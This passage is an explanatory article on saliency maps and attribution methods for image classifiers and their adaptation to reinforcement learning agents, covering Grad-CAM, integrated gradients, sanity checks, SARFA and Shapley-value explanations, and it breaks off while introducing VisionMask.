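# Applying gradient-based saliency maps to reinforcement learning agents, text models and video models

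## How saliency maps work on image classifiers, and what they rely on

A saliency map scores each part of a model's input by how much it influences one chosen output. An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. For these models, the parts are pixels or small regions, and people usually draw the saliency scores as a heatmap over the photograph. Engineers use these maps to look for the cause of a mistake, or to find out that a network that seems to recognise boats relies on the water. Attribution means assigning an output to parts of the input, and a saliency map is an attribution drawn as a picture.

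Researchers developed the standard saliency methods between 2013 and 2017, mostly for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and record where each filter responds. These methods are still commonly taught. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents the plain gradient map first and Grad-CAM right after it.

### From the plain gradient to Grad-CAM

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, asked which pixels of a given image most influence the score of a given class. If the classifier were linear, with score $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$ for class $c$ and image $x$, the answer would be easy: the pixels with the largest weights. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient of the score with respect to the image:

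$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

The target is the single number being differentiated, here the class score. Backpropagation, the procedure that carries derivatives from the output back towards the input during training, computes the derivatives for all pixels in one pass. Simonyan and colleagues then took absolute values and, for a colour image, kept the largest of the three channels at each pixel. They used the raw class score, before the softmax (the final step that turns scores into probabilities adding up to one), because the probability of "dog" can rise when only the score for "cat" falls. They gave that reason for a companion technique in the same paper, but it applies to saliency maps too.

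The gradient measures only how much the score would change if a pixel changed by a tiny amount. A pixel can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, but all of the rise happens before $x = 1$. At $x = 2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero even though $x$ alone produced the output. This is usually called saturation.

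The modification that needs the least computation multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, $x \odot \partial S_c / \partial x$, where $\odot$ means entry by entry. In a linear model, this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. It doesn't help with the flat curve above, since 2 times 0 is still 0. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) also point out in *SmoothGrad* that a pixel whose value is zero will always be zero in the map. If black is 0, the map for a black ball on a white background leaves out the ball.

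Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by looking at more than one point. It needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing there"; for photographs they used a black image. One moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the difference between the two:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

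On the flat curve, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from the baseline to the input and 0 for the second half. The average gradient of one half, multiplied by the difference of 2 between input and baseline, gives $x$ its full credit of 1. The attributions always add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a sum over some 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral, and completeness provides a way to check the result. The black ball still gets no credit when the baseline is black, because its pixels do not differ from the baseline.

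Integrated gradients has the strongest theoretical backing of these methods, but that backing is limited. Several sets of axioms single it out, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), but each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective".

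Raw gradient maps also look terrible. They scatter bright specks over the whole picture, and nobody can tell by looking whether the specks reflect how the network decides. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image by an amount too small for a person to see and found that the derivatives swung sharply along the way, which suggests that much of the speckle is meaningless local variation. SmoothGrad averages it out by adding random noise to the image $n$ times and taking the mean of the maps:

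$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} E(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $E$ can be any of the gradient methods. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, as they openly acknowledged, and found that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking ones. Using more than 50 samples made little visible difference.

Guided backpropagation gets a clean picture by other means, and changes the backward pass itself. In ordinary backpropagation a ReLU unit lets the gradient through wherever the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also throws away every negative gradient that arrives there. With $f^l$ for the unit's activation and $R^{l+1}$ for the signal coming down from the layer above, the rule is

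$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\; \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\; R^{l+1}$$

where each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The maps are crisp, with every whisker in place. They are also no longer the gradient of the class score.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) abandons the gradient in favour of bookkeeping. It starts with the output score as a stock of "relevance" and hands it down layer by layer, with each unit dividing its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

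$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

In this formula, $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ in the lower layer, $w_{jk}$ is its weight into unit $k$ above, and $R_k$ is the relevance already assigned to unit $k$. Leaving aside the network's constant terms (biases), the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Among the many variants, LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero, and LRP-γ favours positive weights. The family is closer to the gradient methods than it looks, because LRP-ε gives the same result as gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases. One objection to LRP is that its attributions depend on how a function is implemented. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks, $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$ and $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$, which return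 the same output for every input but receive different LRP attributions.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, does not go back to the pixels at all. It stops at a convolutional layer, normally the last one. Such a layer holds a stack of feature maps, each a small grid that shows where in the image one learned pattern appears. The late layers respond to things like object parts and still keep track of where those parts are. For feature map $A^k$ with $Z$ cells, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the cells to get one weight, then adds up the weighted maps and drops whatever is negative:

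$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

A toy case with two feature maps of four cells each shows the whole calculation. Suppose that the average gradients are 0.5 for the first map and −0.25 for the second. Then

$$0.5 \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix} - 0.25 \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & -0.75 \\ -0.25 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\;\text{ReLU}\;}\; \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

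The bottom right of the image supports the class most, and the top left supports it half as much. The 3 in the top right is the strongest activation anywhere, but the ReLU sets that cell to zero because the pattern it belongs to counts against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues intended this, because negative cells probably belong to some other object in the picture, and without the ReLU the maps spilled over onto it. The resulting heatmap is coarse. In VGG-16, a widely used classifier of the time, the last convolutional layer is a 14 by 14 grid, which has to be stretched to the size of the photograph. To recover detail, they multiplied the stretched heatmap by the guided backpropagation map and called the product Guided Grad-CAM.

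Perturbation methods change or remove part of the input, run the model again and record how much the output changes. The simplest, occlusion, covers one patch at a time and scores patch $i$ as $S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus i})$, where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the image with that patch covered. This score measures the effect of a finite change to the image, and computing it requires no access to the network's internals. But occlusion requires a run of the model for every patch, whereas Grad-CAM requires one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Also, a photograph with a grey square in the middle is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall as much because the square is unfamiliar as because it hides part of the image.

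### Faithfulness, plausibility and the standard tests

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it matches what drives the model's output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, gives a strict version of this requirement, in which the map should mark all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Plausibility is how convincing the attribution looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. For example, if a network recognises a cow by the grass, a map that outlines the cow is plausible but unfaithful.

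Selvaraju and colleagues tested both how well people could interpret the maps and how faithful the maps were to the network. In the first test, they showed workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site maps for images with two labelled objects and asked which object each map was for. The workers were right 61 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44 percent with guided backpropagation, which is worse than chance even though its maps are crisp. To test faithfulness, they used occlusion as the reference and measured how well each method's ranking of patches agreed with it over 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM did better, but 0.254 is low on a scale where 1 is full agreement, so Grad-CAM, occlusion or both must be a rather poor guide to what the network uses.

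In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a minimal requirement, that a map explaining a trained model should at least change when what the model has learned changes. In their randomization test, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and compared the map at every stage with the original. They also randomized single layers on their own. In a second test, they shuffled all the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The models were Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

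The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly moved, even with every weight in the network random. Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell awkwardly in between: the sign of the scores scrambled almost as soon as the top layers went, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible through many further stages, because both methods multiply by the image and the image has a bird in it. Anyone who looked only at absolute brightness would have missed the difference. (In the paper's algebra for a linear model, integrated gradients comes out at half its proper size. That looks like a slip, since completeness requires the full weight.)

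Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no model or training but produces images very similar to some saliency maps. They also explained where the edges come from in a network with a single convolutional layer. In such a network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring ReLU units are active. The pattern of active units is the same across a uniform patch of sky and changes only at an edge.

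Two later papers make it hard to keep judging saliency methods by this influential result, as people did for a while. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) observed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the digit is the only thing in a digit image, so a trained and a random network could both depend on it, and similar maps from the two would prove nothing against the method. They built tasks where the correct maps for the two networks were known to differ. In one, they joined two small photographs from different groups of objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation passed this test, marking both halves for a random network and only the espresso for the trained one.

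Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, investigated why guided backpropagation and LRP did badly on the randomization test but clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients on an occlusion test. They found two causes. First, the usual measure of similarity between two maps depends on how the maps vary together. Random noise does not vary together with anything, so a method that returned fresh noise every time would score very well on the randomization test, and noisy gradient maps benefit in the same way. Second, randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. In their experiment on VGG-16, the LRP maps left it dark both times.

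So the test can expose a map that doesn't depend on the model, but it can't rank the methods that pass, though people still run it. A version that needs less compute, which *REPEAT* (2024) credits to Hedström and colleagues, compares the trained network with a fully random one instead of randomizing it layer by layer. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the formula as the relative increase in the entropy of the map's scores, a measure of their disorder, from the trained network to the random one.

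The other standard pair of tests edits the image and leaves the model unchanged. The deletion test removes pixels in order of saliency, highest first, and plots the class score. If the map is faithful, the score should fall steeply, giving a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores the sharp pixels in the same order, so a faithful map should give a large area. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both tests. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), their deletion test sets pixels to zero, while their insertion test starts from a blur. Other papers use the same test names but replace the removed pixels differently. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025), for instance, uses a blurred image in both tests and changes 1.8 percent of the pixels at a time.

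The results of deletion and insertion tests depend on how the tests are set up. Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that a score may drop simply because the network has never seen anything like the damaged image. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the curves also change with the size of the pieces and with whether the test uses the predicted class or the correct one. Researchers have tried retraining the network on the damaged images, and several attribution methods then did about as well as a random ordering. They have also tried filling the holes with more natural content. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) instead subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, and does the whole evaluation with two kinds of perturbation.

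Whatever fills the missing pixels, these scores mean little without a random ordering for comparison. *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports areas under the insertion curve of 0.932 for Grad-CAM and 0.925 for a variant of it on a plant disease classifier. Restoring pixels in random order scored 0.902, so the maps beat chance by only 0.030 and 0.023. Grad-CAM also passed a randomization test on the same network, as its maps became nearly uniform once the top layers were randomized.

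### What an image classifier supplies for free

All of this took place under unusually favorable conditions. Image classifiers provide six things that help in making a saliency map and are easy to overlook until they are missing.

1. There is one obvious target: the score of the class that the network chose, or of another class that someone wants to ask about.
2. The inputs are continuous. A pixel can get slightly brighter, so a derivative describes a change that could really happen, and the half-dark images along the path of integrated gradients are still images.
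3. Some late layer keeps spatial position. Without one, Grad-CAM has nothing to draw.
4. A tolerable baseline exists. A black image is a valid input in which there is nothing to see, and the classifier gives it scores near zero. It is only tolerable, for the sake of the black ball.
5. One input goes with one output. The network remembers no earlier photograph, so whatever explains the score is in this one.
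6. The map is a picture that a person can check at a glance.

An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues did the most to make saliency methods popular. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, and it classified 82 percent of new images correctly. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair. When the researchers checked the training data, they found that 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. They added male nurses and female doctors, and accuracy rose to 90 percent after retraining. The problem was clear without a deletion curve, though the retraining did more than the maps to confirm the diagnosis.

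The abstract of the same paper lists reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, among the uses to which Grad-CAM already applies. The closing sentence is more cautious and leaves to future work the explanation of decisions in "domains such as reinforcement learning, natural language processing and video applications". Each of the three breaks a different set of the conditions:

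- In reinforcement learning the target is open (the chosen action's probability, its estimated value and the value of the whole situation all qualify), the output often depends on earlier frames as well as the present one, many agents flatten their last convolutional layer and lose the positions in it, and a person who glances at one frame of a game seldom knows what the agent should have relied on.
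- In natural language processing the inputs are discrete words with nothing halfway between them and no agreed counterpart to the black image, the usual models have no grid of positions in space for Grad-CAM to use, and a model that writes text produces a long series of outputs, each of which becomes input for the next.
- In video the pixels stay continuous and a classifier still offers one obvious target, but its layers may blend one moment into another, "nothing there" could mean black frames or a frozen picture, and nobody can check at a glance a map that runs through time.

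## Choosing which output of a reinforcement learning agent to explain

Each time a reinforcement learning agent chooses an action, its network may compute several quite different numbers. Making a saliency map requires picking one of them, and the map depends heavily on which one is picked.

At each step the agent receives a state $s$, which in a video game is usually the last few frames on the screen. It takes an action $a$, such as steering left, and gets a reward $r$, such as the points it has just scored. Its policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value $V(s)$ is the future reward it can expect from a state, and the Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is what it can expect if it takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes distant rewards count for less:

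$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \;\Big|\; s_t = s,\, a_t = a\Big], \qquad V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, Q(s,a)$$

Suppose a racing game shows a fuel gauge and the tank is nearly empty. The low reading lowers the value of the situation, and it lowers the Q-values of steering left and steering right by about the same amount, so it has no effect on which way the agent steers. A saliency map of the value, or of the Q-value of steering left, would highlight the gauge, but a map of the policy would not. All three maps would be correct. The value map shows what affects how well the agent expects to do, the Q-value map shows what affects how well it expects to do if it steers left, and the policy map shows what makes it prefer one action to the others.

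The agent's architecture limits which outputs can be explained. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs only Q-values, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. An actor-critic agent has an actor that outputs the policy and a critic that outputs the value, but it usually doesn't output Q-values.

### Gradients of value and advantage

A real racing game shows much the same thing as the invented fuel gauge. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a variant of the DQN on games for the old Atari 2600 console, which became the standard test for such agents. After the convolutional layers, their dueling network splits into two streams. One estimates $V(s)$, and the other estimates the advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state.

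"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" computes separate saliency maps for two streams of an agent's network as it plays the racing game Enduro. One stream estimates the value of the current state, and the other estimates the advantage of each action over the alternatives. Each map uses the gradient of a stream's output with respect to the input frames, as Simonyan and colleagues had done with class scores. The value map highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the score display. The advantage map was close to blank on an open road, but highlighted a car when it was immediately ahead and steering mattered.

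Two moments from one game only illustrate the distinction. The algebra behind it holds for any dueling network, though. The network combines its streams as

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Differentiating both sides shows that the gradient of a Q-value is the gradient of $V$ plus a correction from the advantages. Only the correction differs between actions, so only the correction can bear on the choice. On an open road it is close to zero, and the Q-value's map is more or less the value map. Someone who computed it to find out why the car drifted left would be looking at what makes the road promising. One way around this is to use the difference between two Q-values as the target, say $Q(s,\text{left}) - Q(s,\text{right})$, because $V$ then cancels.

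A saliency map of this network's value stream explains an average over all actions, including those that would crash the car. Averaging the equation over all actions cancels the advantage terms, so $V(s)$ equals the average Q-value. But the agent takes the best action, so the value of its situation is the highest Q-value. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this formula moves both streams away from their original meaning, but they chose it because it made training more stable.

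### Blurring a region or masking an object

Gradient maps of Atari agents tend to look as bad as gradient maps of photographs. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, suggested a reason: a gradient may point towards changes of the screen that could never happen in the game. They replaced it with a perturbation method that blurs one small region at a time. For frame $I_t$ and location $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

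$$I'_t = I_t \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + \text{blur}(I_t) \odot M_{ij}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is a soft round spot centred on the location. Blurring the ball in Pong makes the agent less certain where the ball is, without adding the hard edges of a grey square. The method has one score for the actor and one for the critic:

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I) - u(I') \rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2$$

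Here $u$ is the list of logits, the actor's raw scores before the softmax. Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 by 80 frame, so each map required 256 altered frames.

The actor's and critic's saliency maps differed a great deal, even though one network produced both outputs from the same frame. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien while the agent was aiming at it, and the critic's map highlighted it later, just before the agent received the points for hitting it. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the trained actor's map centred on the ball and the paddle, while the critic's map centred on the corner of the wall where the agent tended to dig a tunnel. People formed these interpretations after watching the maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, later examined such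 interpretations and concluded that saliency maps are better for exploring an agent than for explaining it.

Both scores square the changes, which removes their sign, so a region that supports an action looks the same as one that counts against it. The actor's score also sums the changes over all actions, so a bright region may concern an action that the agent was very unlikely to take. Because the score uses logits, a perturbation that adds the same amount to every logit raises $S_\pi$ even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Greydanus and colleagues preferred logits because they produced sharper maps, but sharpness bears on a map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

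Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, kept the sign and restricted the score to one action. They also scored whole objects instead of pixels. Their program found the objects by template matching, which means sliding a small picture of, say, a ghost across the screen and marking where it fits. It then painted over one object at a time in the background colour and recorded the change in the Q-value of the chosen action:

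$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o, a)$$

where $s_o$ is the screen without object $o$. A positive $w$ marks an object from which the agent expects to profit, and a negative $w$ marks one it would be better off without. They put the cost at $2k$ runs of the network for $k$ objects. In fact $k+1$ would do, since the Q-value of the untouched screen is the same every time.

Iyer and colleagues tested the maps on 40 people using Ms. Pac-Man. Participants watched a five-second clip, then judged whether three frames of an object map came from that clip or a different one. They were right 61.0 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and improved from 56.5 percent in the first half of the trials to 65.5 percent in the second. The maps therefore contain some recognisable information about the play, but people could match a map to a clip without knowing why Ms. Pac-Man turned right. A large $w$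 may not explain that choice either, because a ghost that threatens her whichever way she goes lowers every Q-value and so gets a large $w$ for every action.

### SARFA: isolating the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA ("specific and relevant feature attribution"), a score designed to deal with this problem. Its leading example is a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. A white knight makes the move possible by protecting the bishop. The white queen plays no part in the move, but removing it ruins White's prospects whatever White plays, so the earlier scores mark it as important. The actor's formula also gives a high score to a black pawn on c6, because removing the pawn would make a different bishop move more attractive.

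SARFA takes the Q-values before and after the removal of a feature and combines them in four steps. Let $\hat{a}$ be the action to explain and $s'$ the state without the feature. A softmax first turns the Q-values into shares that add up to one, and the score looks at how far the share of $\hat{a}$ falls:

$$P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$$

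If every Q-value drops by the same amount, the shares stay put and $\Delta p$ is zero, which takes care of the white queen. The second step leaves out $\hat{a}$, applies a softmax to the remaining actions, and measures how much their shares relative to one another have moved. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ:

$$D = \sum_{a \neq \hat{a}} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\, \log \frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}$$

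The third step converts the divergence into a similarity between 0 and 1, and the fourth takes the harmonic mean of the similarity and the fall in share, which is low whenever either of them is low:

$$K = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

For example, suppose the Q-values are (2, 1, 0) and the agent takes the first action, whose share is 0.665. The table gives the scores of three features and the Q-values after each is removed. For comparison, it also includes the scores of Iyer and colleagues and Greydanus and colleagues, using the highest Q-value in place of the value and the Q-values in place of the logits.

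| Q-values without the feature | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA | Change in $Q$ of the chosen action | Squared change in value, halved | Squared change in logits, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.243 | 1 | 0.39 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, 1, 2) | 0.243 | 0.684 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The feature in the top row is like the white queen. Removing it lowers the expected return of every action but doesn't change which one the agent chooses, and only SARFA gives it a score of zero. The feature in the middle row supports only the chosen action, and SARFA ranks it highest. Removing the feature in the bottom row doesn't change the value of the chosen action but makes the third action equally good, as removing the pawn on c6 did for the other bishop move. The logit score ranks this feature first, the change in Q-value gives it zero, and SARFA ranks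 it just below the middle one.

Whether the feature should count depends on the question. If someone asks why the agent took the first action *instead of* the third, a feature that makes the third action worse is a good answer. Puri and colleagues call such a feature irrelevant to the move, and SARFA lowers its score for affecting the other actions, though the reduction is tiny in this example.

The SARFA score also depends on the units of reward. If every Q-value in the example is ten times as large, the actions keep the same ranking, but the middle row scores 0.67 and the bottom row 0.15. Agents that play identically can therefore produce different maps if one game awards 100 points for an alien and another awards 1. The harmonic mean only makes sense for positive numbers, so the formula doesn't cover a feature whose removal makes the action *more* likely. SARFA also needs a finite list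 of actions to compare, which a robot with continuous movements does not have.

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of strong club players. Each player saw 15 puzzles, some without a map and some with a map from one of three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
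| Greydanus and colleagues' score | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues' score | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The paper's text contradicts its table. The text calls the maps made with Iyer and colleagues' score "marginally better" than no map, but in the table, players solved fewer than half as many puzzles with these maps as with no map and took 25 seconds longer. The introduction also claims that SARFA improves accuracy by nearly 25 percent and cuts time by 31 percent over existing approaches, but neither figure follows from the table. The table is probably more reliable than the text, but the study ought to be repeated.

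Taken at face value, the results show that a bad map can hurt players' performance, since they did better with no map than with either of the rival maps. But the study doesn't show that SARFA's maps are faithful. Each puzzle has one correct move, which Stockfish finds, so a map of the pieces involved in that move is a hint, and the experiment measures how much the hint helps.

The same goes for a second test, in which three players rated above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's ranking of the pieces matched theirs with an area under the curve of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This shows that SARFA highlights what experts would highlight. Stockfish 10 also isn't a reinforcement learning agent. It searches through moves with a hand-built evaluation, and nobody can take a gradient through it, which is one reason Puri and colleagues wanted a method that needs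 only the scores. They also applied SARFA to learned agents for Go, chess and three Atari games, but judged those maps by eye.

A method that only removes pieces from a chess position cannot credit an empty square, even when that square is the whole point of a move. Removing a king leaves an illegal position, so Puri and colleagues left the kings in place. They also removed only one piece at a time, so two pieces that could each do the same job may both seem unimportant.

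### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

All the scores so far treat features singly. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, consider every combination. Take a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2, and a vote needs a majority. Any two parties can pass a vote and no party can do it alone, so the Shapley value gives each of them a third of the power, including the one with two seats. In general, let $F$ be the set of features and $v(C)$ the result when only the features in the subset $C$ take part. The credit of feature $i$ is its average contribution over all orders in which the features could join:

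$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The credits add up to the difference between the result with all features and the result with none. Features that contribute equally get equal credit, and features that never contribute get zero. Together with a condition on how credits combine across games, these requirements determine the credits uniquely. The formula doesn't specify what $v$ should be for an agent, and researchers had often used the value function or the policy without much discussion.

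*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) argues that applying Shapley values to the value function does not explain how well the agent performs. One of its examples is a grid of four squares in two rows, where the features are the agent's coordinates $x$ and $y$. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and the best move from every square is north. The value of going north is therefore 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row.

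For a square in the lower row, someone who knows neither coordinate would predict the average, 8.5. Learning $y$ would lower the prediction to 8, a change of −0.5. Someone who knows only $x$ would also predict 8.5, and learning $y$ would again lower the prediction to 8. The change is −0.5 in both orders, so the Shapley value of $y$ is −0.5. But the contribution of $y$ to performance is 0, because the agent would still go north and collect 8 if $y$ were hidden from it.

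Besides crediting a coordinate the agent could do without, Shapley values of the value function can give no credit to inputs the agent needs. An optimal noughts-and-crosses player that faces another optimal player always draws, so its value function is 0 in every position. The Shapley values are then 0 for every square of the board, even when the opponent has two in a row and only those two marks let the agent see that it must block to avoid losing.

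Explaining the policy is better but can still mislead about performance. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates three things one might explain: *behaviour*, the action the agent takes; *outcomes*, the reward it then collects; and *predictions*, anyone's estimate of that reward, including the agent's own value function. For example, a self-driving car reaches a junction where left and right lead to the destination by equally long routes, and a road sign points right. The sign fully explains the turn but does not affect the length of the trip. At the next junction the sign points left, and a right turn leads off the map. The correct turn there brings a total reward of 9, and a random turn brings 4 on average. If the car can work out the turn from either the direction or the distance on the sign, the two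 share the difference of 5 equally, so each gets a credit of 2.5.

By this scheme, maps of $V$ and $Q$ explain predictions, and SARFA and maps of the policy explain behaviour, but none of them explains outcomes. To explain outcomes, one has to let the agent act on partial information in the state of interest, let it act normally everywhere else, and measure its return. For example, in a simulated taxi that has yet to pick up its passenger, Beechey and colleagues found that knowing the destination lowered performance, because a taxi that knows the destination but not the passenger's location becomes more likely to drive towards the destination without the passenger.

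Outcomes are the right thing to explain to someone deciding which sensors a vehicle can do without, but someone asking why the vehicle turned right needs an explanation of its behaviour.

The agent's network needs a value for every feature, so using partial information means deciding what the agent would do without some features. Beechey and colleagues average its behaviour over the states that it actually visits and that match the known features. Unlike covering up part of a photograph, this avoids feeding the network impossible inputs. But it is unfaithful to how the agent decides, because it can credit a feature for the information it carries even if the agent doesn't use it. In their worked version of the road example, the car only ever follows the arrow on the sign, yet the arrow and the distance each get a credit of 0.25 for the turn. The distance gets credit because, on this route,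 it happens to reveal which junction the car has reached. Filling in the missing features independently of the known ones would give an unused feature zero credit, but it can produce states that could never occur. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and leave the choice to the user.

The number of subsets doubles with every feature, and each subset needs an average over all states, so the computation for the exact calculation grows as $2^{|F|} \times |S|$, where $|F|$ is the number of features and $|S|$ the number of states. The 80 by 80 Atari frame has 6,400 pixels, and even its 256 blurred patches would give $2^{256}$ subsets, which is too many to evaluate.

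*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains neural networks to estimate Shapley values. One network learns what the agent would do on average given any subset of features, and another learns to output the Shapley values for a state directly. Explaining outcomes requires an additional network that estimates the reward the agent would collect. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where exact values are available, the mean squared error of the estimates fell below 0.01. Replacing the first network with single random samples halved the training time for explanations of behaviour.

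On the largest version of Mastermind, with 36 features and at least $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ states, training converged after roughly as many updates as on somewhat smaller versions. Nobody can compute the exact values at that size, and Beechey and Şimşek point out that convergence does not guarantee accuracy, since the second network may have learned to explain the errors of the first. In the one position they examined, the credit went to the recent guesses, as a good player would expect, and none went to the empty rows. That is encouraging, but 36 features are far fewer than the pixels on a screen, and Beechey and Şimşek have not tested the explanations on users.

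### Learning a mask for each action

In 2025, Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, took pixels as their features and gave up on scoring them separately. Their system, VisionMask, is a second neural network that looks at the game screen and draws one mask for every available action, with a number between 0 and 1 at each pixel. The mask $m_i$ for action $i$ works as a stencil. Where it is 1 the agent sees the screen $s$, and where it is 0 the agent sees a reference image $r$, normally the game's empty background:

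$$s_i = s \odot m_i + r \odot (1 - m_i)$$

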